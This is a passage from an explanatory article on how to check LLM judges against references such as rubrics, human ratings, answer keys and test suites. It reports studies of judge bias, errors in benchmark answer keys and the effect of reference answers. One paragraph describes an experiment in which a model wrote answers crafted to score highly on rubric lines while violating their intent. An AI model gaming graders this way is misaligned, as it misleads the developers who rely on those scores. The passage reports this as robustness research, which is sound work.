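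In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on judges that score one answer at a time. They reversed the numbers on the scoring scale but left the descriptions unchanged, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score either way.

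Judges also vary when nothing changes. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found low consistency between repeated runs of the same judge. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale twice and compared the agreement between those two runs with the agreement between the normal and reversed scales. The difference is the part that they attribute to the reversal. These are four of their seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries scored from 1 to 5:

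| Judge | Normal scale, two runs | Normal and reversed scale | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Reversing the scale accounts for much more of Gemma's disagreement than of gpt-5.4's, although the two look equally robust in the third column, because Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when the scale stays the same. The difference between reversed-scale and same-scale disagreement exceeded a tolerance of 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the statistical evidence was also strong in 25 of those. Larger models were not reliably better, since the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

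Neither test reveals the correct score. In the scale test, both scores come from the judge, so the difference between them reflects only its errors. If a judge gives a summary 4 on the normal scale and 3 on the reversed one, at least one of the scores is off by half a point or more, but the correct score could be 3, 4 or even 2. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the two scores to avoid relying on one direction, without assuming that the errors cancel. If the correct score is 2, the average of 3.5 is still 1.5 points too high. A judge that rated every summary excellent on both scales would pass the test, even if the summaries were poor.

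Li and colleagues changed the order in which the prompt lists the score descriptions, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, and compared the results with human scores. On the benchmark BiGGen Bench, a random order raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores from 0.569 to 0.596, but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 0.509 to 0.487. The judges' scores alone would have shown that the order mattered, but the human scores were needed to determine which order worked better for each judge.

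### What an uncertain reference can still show

A reference need not be clearly less uncertain than the judge to be useful. An uncertain reference can still show that a judge is badly biased, though it can't confirm that a judge is good. Suppose a developer has 100 answers to medication questions and asks experts to mark them twice with the three-line rubric, once on the strictest readings they would defend and once on the most generous. The averages are 1.6 and 2.2 points. If the judge averages 2.4, it is too lenient by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. If it averages 2.0, its bias is between −0.2 and +0.4, and the developer can't tell whether it is too strict or too lenient.

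Checking each rubric line separately also helps. The dose line has a narrow reference, so a developer can find out how often the judge gets it wrong. If its points are added to those for empathy, the developer sees only a total whose correct value nobody knows. If the reference labels have a known error rate, statistical methods can correct for some of the errors.

Independence is harder to do without, because nobody can tell from the scores how much of an error two judges share. Li and colleagues had human scores for only two of their four datasets. For the main comparisons on the other two, they treated another model's scores, those of GPT-4.1, as correct. They chose GPT-4.1 because it agreed best with the available human scores, but the rank correlations were only 0.60 and 0.64. A judge with the same preferences as GPT-4.1 would look accurate by this standard even where both were wrong.

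### Could a procedure define the score?

Rockwell hardness shows that a quantity can have standards without a clear independent definition. For the C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the steel with a small force, increases the force and then returns to the small one. The hardness is 100 minus the lasting increase in depth divided by 0.002 mm, so an increase of 0.113 mm gives a hardness of 43.5. Laboratories can use this procedure to certify steel blocks without deciding what hardness really is, and factories use the blocks to check their own machines.

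A rubric on its own doesn't specify a procedure in this sense, because it leaves out who reads it and how. A developer could add these. For the empathy line, the quantity might be the share of registered nurses who would mark the line as met after an hour's training with ten worked examples. Each nurse would see the question and the answer, but not the other nurses' verdicts. If the true share for some answer is 60 per cent, a random sample of 25 nurses would estimate it with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. A sample of 100 would halve the standard error.

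Disagreement between nurses no longer makes this quantity uncertain, because the quantity measures that disagreement. With the quantity redefined this way, a reference value can have an uncertainty narrower than the spread of individual readings. A single "met" can't equal 60 per cent, so the developer would have to compare the nurses' share with the judge's probability that a line is met, or compare the judge's verdicts with the nurses' shares over many answers.

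This works only if a second group of nurses with the same training would produce roughly the same shares. Hardness testers meet the equivalent condition because steel and diamond behave much the same everywhere. Whether readers are as consistent has to be tested, and the answer may change as people get used to chatbots. Another drawback of the redefinition is that the line now measures what trained nurses regard as empathy, and patients might disagree with them.

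If the score were defined as whatever a particular model returns with a particular prompt, that judge's bias would be zero by definition, and there would be nothing to check the model against. Rockwell hardness is also defined by a procedure, but other laboratories can build a machine from the written procedure and discover that an existing machine is faulty. A score defined by one model also could no longer be obtained once the developer withdrew the model.

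### When a reader would accept either verdict

Studies that compare judges with people usually collect forced-choice ratings, in which each person picks a single verdict. This can hide the uncertainty that matters most here, because a reader may consider both "met" and "unmet" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. With multi-label ratings, the reader ticks every verdict that seems reasonable, and these form a response set.

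Their formal model connects the two kinds of rating. For a line with two verdicts, the possible response sets are "met only", "unmet only" and "both". Let *θ* list the probabilities that a reader holds each of these sets. A table *E* describes how often readers make a slip and report a different set. A second table *F* gives the probability that a reader with a given set picks each verdict when forced to choose. The forced-choice results are then

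*O* = *F* *E* *θ*.

Without slips, the share of readers who choose "met" is

*θ*(met only) + *f* × *θ*(both),

where *f* is the probability that somebody who accepts both verdicts chooses "met". Suppose the share is 50 per cent. Half the readers may insist on "met" and the other half on "unmet", which would be a real dispute. Or every reader may accept both verdicts and choose at random. The forced-choice data are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, one can recover *θ* from *O* only if the task is fully specified, which means that each response set leads to its own option on the form. Here, the form would need a third option such as "either is reasonable".

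Forcing readers to pick one verdict loses information, which can lead a developer to choose the worse judge. Suppose that readers accept only one verdict for 60 answers. For another 40 they accept both, but choose "unmet" if forced to pick. Judge A is right on all 60 but says "met" for the other 40. Judge B is wrong on 20 of the 60 and says "unmet" for the 40. Judge B agrees with the forced choices on 80 answers and judge A on only 60, so a conventional comparison favours B. Yet the readers would accept all 100 of A's verdicts and only 80 of B's.

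In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets.

The measure of agreement also matters. A developer can compare the judge with the majority verdict, with the shares of readers who chose each verdict, or with the readers' response sets, meaning all the verdicts each reader would accept. Guerdan and colleagues show that two measures can rank judges in opposite orders unless an improvement on one always means an improvement on the other. Their early case study used online comments that people had rated for toxicity by forced choice. Nobody knew how likely raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" were to also accept "toxic", so the study tried several values for this probability. It then checked how often each of five judges'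 ratings would lead to the same decision about whether to allow a comment as the human response sets would.

| Measure used to select the judge | Selected judge and its matching decisions if the probability is 0 | The same if the probability is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority verdict | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% |
| Mean squared error on response sets | Mistral Small, 6% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |
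| Share of verdicts within the response set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |
| Matching decisions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Mistral Small, 100% |

Mistral Small's result ranges from 6 per cent to 100 per cent depending on a number that the forced-choice ratings don't contain. The models are old, but a newer judge wouldn't supply that number. The table also shows that response sets don't guarantee a good choice of judge. At a probability of zero, one measure based on them selected a judge that nearly always made the wrong decision. A measure that reflects what the developer will do with the scores is a safer choice.

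Better rating forms can also save money by reducing the number of ratings needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for selecting judges as collecting three per item on an underspecified task.

### Applying the rubric and choosing the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still return a useless score, because the rubric may not capture the quality the developer cares about. To check the judge, the developer needs verdicts known to be correct under the rubric, but checking the rubric itself requires evidence from outside it, such as whether patients who read high-scoring answers took the right dose.

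Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as a measurement specification. They write the score of answer *x* to prompt *p* as

*M*(*p*, *x*) = *J*(*p*, *x*; *r*),

where *J* is the judge model and *r* the rubric. A new rubric makes a new judge, as any change to the prompt does, so an accuracy figure obtained with one rubric doesn't carry over to another.

In one of their examples, the rubric calls for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, and the judge gives a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days. Since the rubric includes "factual", the high score is at least partly a failure to apply it. If the rubric had required only a helpful tone and clear language, the judge might have applied it perfectly, and the chatbot would still misinform the shop's customers.

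Roy and colleagues also tested how easily a model can exploit a rubric. One model wrote answers designed to score highly on a rubric line while violating its intent, the judge scored them, and another model decided whether each high-scoring answer was an exploit. Rewriting the lines reduced the share of successful exploits from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), hardly changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519. A developer who monitored only agreement would have missed the improvement. The exploit rate is also imperfect, because it depends on a model's opinion of what each line was meant to reward.

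Even the same line can work differently in different rubrics. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on lines scored one at a time with its verdicts on the same lines scored all together. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7 per cent of lines, but all the verdicts matched for only 36 per cent of conversations. The second figure is lower mostly because of the number of lines. With ten lines and independent changes, 88.7 per cent agreement per line would leave about 30 per cent of conversations unchanged. Repeated runs agreed at least 98 per cent of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference between the two ways of scoring.

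The study treats any such change as interference, which is too strict in some cases. If another line reads "explains what to do after an overdose", a careful human might expect less from "explains the risk clearly", because the other line helps clarify what the vague one means. This reason can't justify a change when the lines are only reordered or when the added lines come from an unrelated conversation, and the study tests both.

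Its remedy is to train the judge so that its joint verdicts match the ones it gives when grading each rubric line separately. This raised the share of fully matching answers from 22 to 59 per cent for Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, but didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The training uses the judge's own single-line verdicts as its target, so any leniency in them would carry over into the joint verdicts.

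### How metrology treats ranks and categories

Rubric judgments lack reference values of their own partly because many rubric scores aren't amounts of anything. Marks from 1 to 5 are ordinal, like pain ratings. Labels such as "medical", "legal" and "financial" are nominal, like blood groups, because two of them can only be the same or different. VIM3 counts ordinal properties as measurable quantities but excludes nominal properties from measurement.

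The type of scale affects what a developer can report about a judge. For ordinal marks, reporting how often the judge scored above the reference and how often below is safer than reporting an average bias. A checklist total is easier to interpret because it counts lines, although two lines may not represent equal amounts of quality. Nominal labels have no order, so the developer can only report how often the judge confuses one category with another.

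The draft fourth edition from ISO/IEC still classes ordinal properties as quantities. Its most relevant addition is a chapter of 20 entries on nominal properties. The chapter reserves the word "examination" for finding out which category something belongs to, and it provides counterparts to measurand, standard, uncertainty, calibration and traceability. It also defines the reference value of a nominal property, which is close to what AI developers call a gold label. This entry makes clear that a category label, too, needs a documented source and an uncertainty, but it doesn't supply a reference value for "shows appropriate empathy".

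Commenters on an earlier draft disagreed about the chapter (JCGM, 2023). One argued that measurement should include nominal properties, and another that they don't directly belong to metrology at all. The working group replied that this was a strategic question and kept the separate chapter. It also received a comment about the decades of research on measurement in education and psychology, where people's responses take the place of an instrument's readings. The group considered this too advanced for a basic vocabulary and left it for a possible fifth edition.

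Voting on the current draft ran until 14 July 2026. In June, its catalogue entry still listed it as not published, and no result of the vote appears to be public, so VIM3 remains the edition to use.

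## Answer keys as a reference

Some questions have a single correct answer, which a developer can write down before any model sees the question. An answer key is a list of such answers, with a rule for deciding whether a response matches. Unlike the empathy line, it provides a correct value that doesn't come from the judge. Its reliability depends on how its author found the answers, and recent audits have found many more errors in answer keys than their authors expected.

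### Where the answers come from

The most reliable answer keys are backed by formal proofs. Someone writes the question and the proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the answer can be wrong only if the program has a bug or the question was mistranslated into that language.

Computation can make an answer key nearly certain to be correct. For example, a program can check every way to place eight queens on a chessboard and count the arrangements in which no queen attacks another. It will find 92, and if a program written separately by a second person also finds 92, a shared mistake is unlikely. When the computation uses data, the accuracy of the result also depends on the accuracy of the data. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, computed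 the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from 45,441 experimental records. They call this ground truth "mathematically absolute", which describes the arithmetic better than the records, because a record that gives the wrong efficiency for a cell can introduce an error into the key.

Most keys have weaker support. An informal proof, the kind mathematicians publish in journals, may have a gap that every reader overlooks. Many other keys rest on expert assertion, where a specialist states the answer, perhaps with a short explanation, and a reviewer finds it plausible.

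| Basis of the answer | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | The translation of the question, or (rarely) the checking program |
| Exhaustive or independent computation | The program, the data, or the translation of the question |
| Informal proof | Any step that the author and the reviewers misread |
| Expert assertion | The expert's knowledge, memory or care |

Only formal proof and computation come near to what people mean by "proven".

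For some questions, a developer doesn't need a stored answer. Finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but a program can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors. A test suite can check software in a similar way. The research organisation Epoch AI uses such checks for a set of unsolved mathematical problems, and its *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that they limit what the benchmark can ask. Each answer must be a concrete object or algorithm, which excludes many important questions. Passing a check also doesn't always prove that an answer is correct, since a program that factors every test number within the time limit may still fail on others.

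### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
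| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in the FrontierMath benchmark before it was released. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) also reported that a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers went through the set before the June release, and the final count of problems with fatal errors was higher.

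As systems-analysis.ru points out, the 42 per cent includes changes to problem statements, so it isn't the share of wrong stored answers. Still, it is about eight times the first estimate. The first estimate was probably so much lower because reviewers have to solve a problem to be sure of its answer, and few people will spend days on that. AI systems can attempt every problem, and reviewers can then check the ones where the AI's answer disagrees with the key.

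FrontierMath's automatic scoring couldn't reveal errors in the answer key. A program checks whether the submitted answer equals the stored one, so if the stored answer is wrong, the program rejects the correct answer.

Answer keys based on expert assertion have had similar problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions that subject-matter experts wrote and a computer can grade. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its agent Crow to search the literature and consulting independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers to these questions and supported about 50 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent or so depended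 on interpretation.

A contradiction in the literature doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since papers also contain errors. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, later did its own check and reported that experts disagreed with the key on 18 per cent of a health-focused subset, or 25 per cent under a different rule for counting disagreement. When an answer can't be checked by proof or computation, auditors can only compare one expert's judgment with another's, so the "error rate" depends partly on which expert they accept.

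Haste was part of the cause. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. Ríos also blames the selection of questions, because the benchmark accepted only those that leading models failed. Such a filter raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that the models used as a filter answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly. The filter keeps the 190 questions that the models fail out of the 950 with correct keys. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer to one of these is marked wrong. The finished benchmark has about 240 questions, and about 21 per cent of them have wrong keys, compared with 5 per cent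 of the submissions.

MMLU, an older multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was built without this filter and also has errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 5,700 of its questions and estimated that 6.49 per cent of the full test contained errors. Ba and colleagues' panel of 17 judges contradicted the key on 23 per cent of MMLU items, and at the estimated error rate, wrong keys would explain only a small part of those disagreements.

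### Ambiguous questions and mistranslated ones

A key can also be right for one reading of a question and wrong for another. The answer to "At what temperature does water boil?" is 100 °C at sea level and about 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 metres. The key lists only the answer for the reading its author had in mind, so a model that reasonably chose the other gets no credit. As with the dose line in the paracetamol rubric, the author can usually fix this by adding the missing condition, or by storing several acceptable answers.

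Lean removes ambiguity by forcing the author to choose one reading, but the author might choose the wrong one. Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. Suppose somebody translates this into Lean as a claim about natural numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so the formal claim is false even though the theorem is true. A model could disprove the formal claim in one line, and Lean would rightly accept the disproof. A system that searches for anything Lean will accept is likely to find such an error before it finds a real proof.

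For a benchmark of 68 open problems, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from a collection maintained by Google and had an AI system write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch AI cautions that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. Lean can't detect a mismatch between a formal statement and the original problem, because it processes only the formal statement. Somebody who knows both Lean and the original problem has to compare the two.

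### Matching a response to the key

Even with a correct key, a grader needs a rule for recognising a correct response. A program that compares characters would reject "1/2" if the key is "0.5". A program that searches for the key anywhere in the response would accept "the war ended in 1649, not 1648" if the key is "1648". FrontierMath avoids many of these errors by requiring a Python function that returns the answer as a number or another mathematical object, which a program can compare exactly.

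Numerical answers often need a tolerance. Han and colleagues allowed a relative error of 1 per cent when a question asked for a figure from a single paper, 5 per cent for medians, and 25 per cent for comparisons and trends, but required counts to be exact. Under these rules, a response that counts 119 papers instead of 120 is marked wrong, while one that overstates a difference by 20 per cent is marked correct. These limits are reasonable, but other limits would give different scores.

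Many developers use a model to check answers in ordinary language against the answer key. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares such a judge with human raters on legal questions that have official answers. The raters considered 72.0 per cent of the responses correct, while the judge accepted only 62.1 per cent. It rejected 15 per cent of the correct responses and accepted about 3 per cent of the incorrect ones. Some of the rejected responses were factually consistent with the official answer but less specific.

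Incomplete keys also lead judges to reject correct answers. If the key has "Mark Twain", a strict judge may reject "Samuel Clemens". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers that a judge had compared with stored ones, and found that the judge was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the stored answers were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was incorrect. A developer with a limited budget for human review should spend it on the mismatches.

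### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer key can be used to check a final answer, but not the method that produced it. Someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a method that fails for almost every other fraction. FrontierMath grades only the final answer. To discourage guessing, it uses large numbers or complex objects as answers, so that a guess has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. A model might still compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate it without being able to prove it.

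The format also restricts what a benchmark can test. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports, from experience helping to select problems for competitions with numerical answers, that such problems are surprisingly hard to make as creative as those that ask for a proof.

Whether to deduct marks for poor reasoning is a separate decision, and experts don't always agree on it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached an acceptable conclusion but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, and three model judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 point wrote that the reasoning had omitted the provision. An answer key with the correct conclusion wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because even that examiner accepted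 the conclusion.

### Leaked keys

If a model has seen the key in training, it may answer correctly from memory alone. Developers therefore keep many keys private, but somebody always has access. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions. According to the conflict-of-interest statement by Besiroglu and colleagues, it had access to the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI chose at random and withheld. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but a model that had memorised them should do noticeably worse on the 50 questions whose solutions were withheld. This check is coarse, because a score near 50 per cent on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

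Wrong answers in the key can also help detect leaks. If the key gives a wrong 12-digit number for a problem and a model returns exactly that number, the match is very unlikely to be chance. The model either made the same mistake as the author or had been exposed to the key.

### Why small errors matter near 100 per cent

An answer key with an error rate of only 3 per cent can account for about half of a model's reported errors. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions, that the key is wrong on 30 of them, and that a model gets 30 questions wrong, independently of the key. On average, only about one question is in both groups (0.03 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 0.9). The model's answers will therefore differ from the key on about 59 questions: 29 where only the model is wrong, 29 where only the key is wrong, and one where both are wrong, provided that they don't give the same wrong answer. The model's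 reported score is 94.1 per cent instead of 97.

In general, if *k* is the key's error rate and *e* is the model's, then

reported score = (1 − *k*)(1 − *e*)

share of apparent errors where only the key is wrong = *k*(1 − *e*) ÷ (*k* + *e* − *ke*).

With *k* at 3 per cent, this gives:

| True score of the model | Reported score | Apparent errors where only the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.6% | 11% |
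| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 97% | 94.1% | 49% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

When models were right on 80 per cent of questions, most of the apparent errors a developer studied were real, but when a model is right on 99 per cent, three quarters of them come from mistakes in the key. The table also shows that these mistakes make the relative differences between the best models look smaller. A model with a true error rate of 1 per cent makes a third as many errors as one with a rate of 3 per cent, but its reported error rate is about two thirds as high (4.0 per cent compared with 5.9).

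Errors in the answer key distort rankings less than scores, because independent errors multiply every model's score by the same factor, 1 − *k*, where *k* is the share of wrong keys. The FrontierMath revision seems to fit this. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the revision while rankings stayed broadly similar.

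The calculation fails if the model and the key share errors. An expert and a model may have learned the same misconception from the same textbook, in which case the model gets credit for a wrong answer and nobody notices. Shared errors also limit the common shortcut of auditing only the questions where a model disagrees with the key. In the example, the auditors would check 59 questions instead of 1,000 and would find nearly all the wrong keys. But they would never find the wrong keys that the model had matched, so their corrections could raise its score but not lower it.

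### What a key does for a judge

A developer can put the stored answer into a grading model's prompt. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people then marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or not sure.

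Five of the models also served as judges, with no reference answer, with an answer that the judge had written itself, or with one written by a human. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Could GPT-4o answer the question itself? | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
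|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct one of two responses | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade a single response | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a human answer, GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions it couldn't answer itself. Using its own answer as a reference made its judgments of those responses slightly worse, since it was comparing them with its own mistake. With a human answer, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better than GPT-4o could without one.

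The design probably makes the human reference answers look somewhat better than they are. The annotators had the same reference answers as the judge when they marked the responses, so the gold labels weren't fully independent of the judge's input. Krumdick and colleagues also excluded the 14 per cent of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, which would have been the hardest to judge.

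A reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges given its human-checked answers as references reached an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human answers and 0.46 with no reference. With references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong, the average was 0.21. A developer can therefore let a model draft the key but should still check it. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

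More recent judges have the same weakness on harder material. Han and colleagues had six systems answer their 755 solar-cell questions and asked judges to grade the 4,530 responses, of which only 20.4 per cent were correct. The judges graded with the answer key, with the passages and database queries that the system had used, or with only the question and the response.

| Judge | What it saw | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Reported accuracy (true value 20.4%) |
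|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Passages and queries | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Question and response only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Passages and queries | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Question and response only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

Given the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no grading errors. When it was instead given eight passages, which are too few to establish a median over hundreds of papers, the accuracy it reported was still nearly correct, but only because it rejected almost as many correct responses as it accepted wrong ones. Qwen3-14B, which saw only the question and the response, gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, which was right on just 4.2 per cent of questions.

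*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes a reason why judges need the key. Without it, a judge has to solve the question itself and compare the response with its own solution. Suppose the judge correctly solves a share *c* of multiple-choice questions with *n* options, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the judge accepts only responses that match its own solution, it rejects a share 1 − *c* of correct responses and accepts a share (1 − *c*)/(*n* − 1) of wrong ones. With *c* at 70 per cent and four options, these shares are 30 and 10 per cent.

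For free-text answers, *n* is very large, so a judge of this kind would almost never accept a wrong response. In Han and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5.5 does lean towards rejection, but Qwen3-14B accepted nearly half of the wrong responses. Weaker judges evidently also accept responses that only sound right.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tested in three languages tended to give incorrect answers too much credit when they had no reference. In the most extreme case, adding the reference reversed 85 per cent of the verdicts. Where humans had also marked the answers, the changed verdicts generally agreed with theirs. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them, although its error rates may differ on open questions. *Reference-Free Rating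 of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when judges rated responses on a scale without a reference, their ratings bunched near the top.

### When the judge and the key disagree

A judge doesn't always follow the key it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. Half of the responses matched the replacement, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50 per cent. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent. Judges often rejected responses that matched the reference exactly, apparently because those responses conflicted with their own knowledge. When the replacement was the answer a judge would have given itself, accuracy barely fell.

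Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this limitation is less serious in stronger models, although they call it fundamental. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same questions. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't.

In other settings, judges follow a wrong reference too readily. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI system passes to software tools. Replacing one value in the reference with a wrong one made the judges accept correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often on two benchmarks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges that received a deliberately false solution gave some correct student answers almost no marks.

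These results are compatible if judges resist a false reference about a familiar fact but defer to it when they would have to work out the answer themselves. That would be unfortunate, because most errors in a difficult key are in answers that have to be worked out. The effect of a wrong key would also depend on the judge, which may overrule the key on some questions and follow it on others, whereas a matching program rejects the correct answer every time.

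### What a key doesn't cover

An answer key helps only if the question has a single acceptable answer, or a short list of them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges given a reference answer with judges given a checklist. Given a reference, the small judge Kev-4B was right on 88 per cent of items that had one correct answer. On a test of whether responses followed precise instructions, it was right on 28 per cent of items with a reference and 50 per cent with a checklist. An instruction such as "write three sentences without the letter e" has countless correct responses, and a sample response doesn't help the judge recognise the others.

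A reference can even do harm in such cases. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that looked for errors in 310 summaries and found signs that a reference summary led it to flag correct sentences, presumably because they weren't in the reference. The effect was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. On another task, a reference answer raised the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect responses, from 0.645 to 0.919.

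In the paracetamol rubric, a grader can therefore use a key to decide whether a response "states the correct dose". It could also use the key to check whether the stated risk is real, which is part of "explains the risk clearly". For clarity and empathy, a developer could store an example answer, but that would show only one way to earn the points.

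## Compilers and test suites as a reference

Most programming tasks have many correct answers. Ten programmers who write a function to sort a list of names will probably write ten different functions, but a developer can run them all and check whether the names come out in order. Execution is a good reference because the result doesn't depend on any judge's opinion, but it can only settle narrower questions than whether a program is correct.

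### What each outcome establishes

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can execute. It first checks the language's static rules, those it can check without running the program, which might include a ban on storing text in a variable reserved for whole numbers. Like a proof assistant, a compiler is seldom wrong about whether a program obeys its rules. But a payroll program that subtracts the bonus instead of adding it will still compile. Languages differ in how much they check before a program runs. Python finds syntax errors at that stage, but a misspelled variable name usually causes an error only when the computer reaches that line.

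A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one.

| Outcome | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | It obeys the static rules of the language | Whether it does what anybody wanted |
| It passes a test | It gave the expected output on that input, in that run | All other inputs, and whether the expected output was right |
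| It fails a test | Its output differed from the expected one | Whether the program, the test or the computer's set-up was at fault |

Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. A single failure on a fair test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

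### The test oracle problem

Somebody also has to know the expected output. Software engineers use the term "test oracle", which dates from 1978, for whatever decides whether an output is correct. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no usable oracle. People often write a program because they don't know the answer. If a simulation predicts the stress in a new bridge, nobody has a list of correct stresses to compare it with, and calculating them by hand may be impractical.

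Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the ground truth as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. They use it to define two properties of a real oracle. If *D*(*a*) means that the real oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and *G*(*a*) means that the ground truth does, then

the oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*)

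the oracle is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*).

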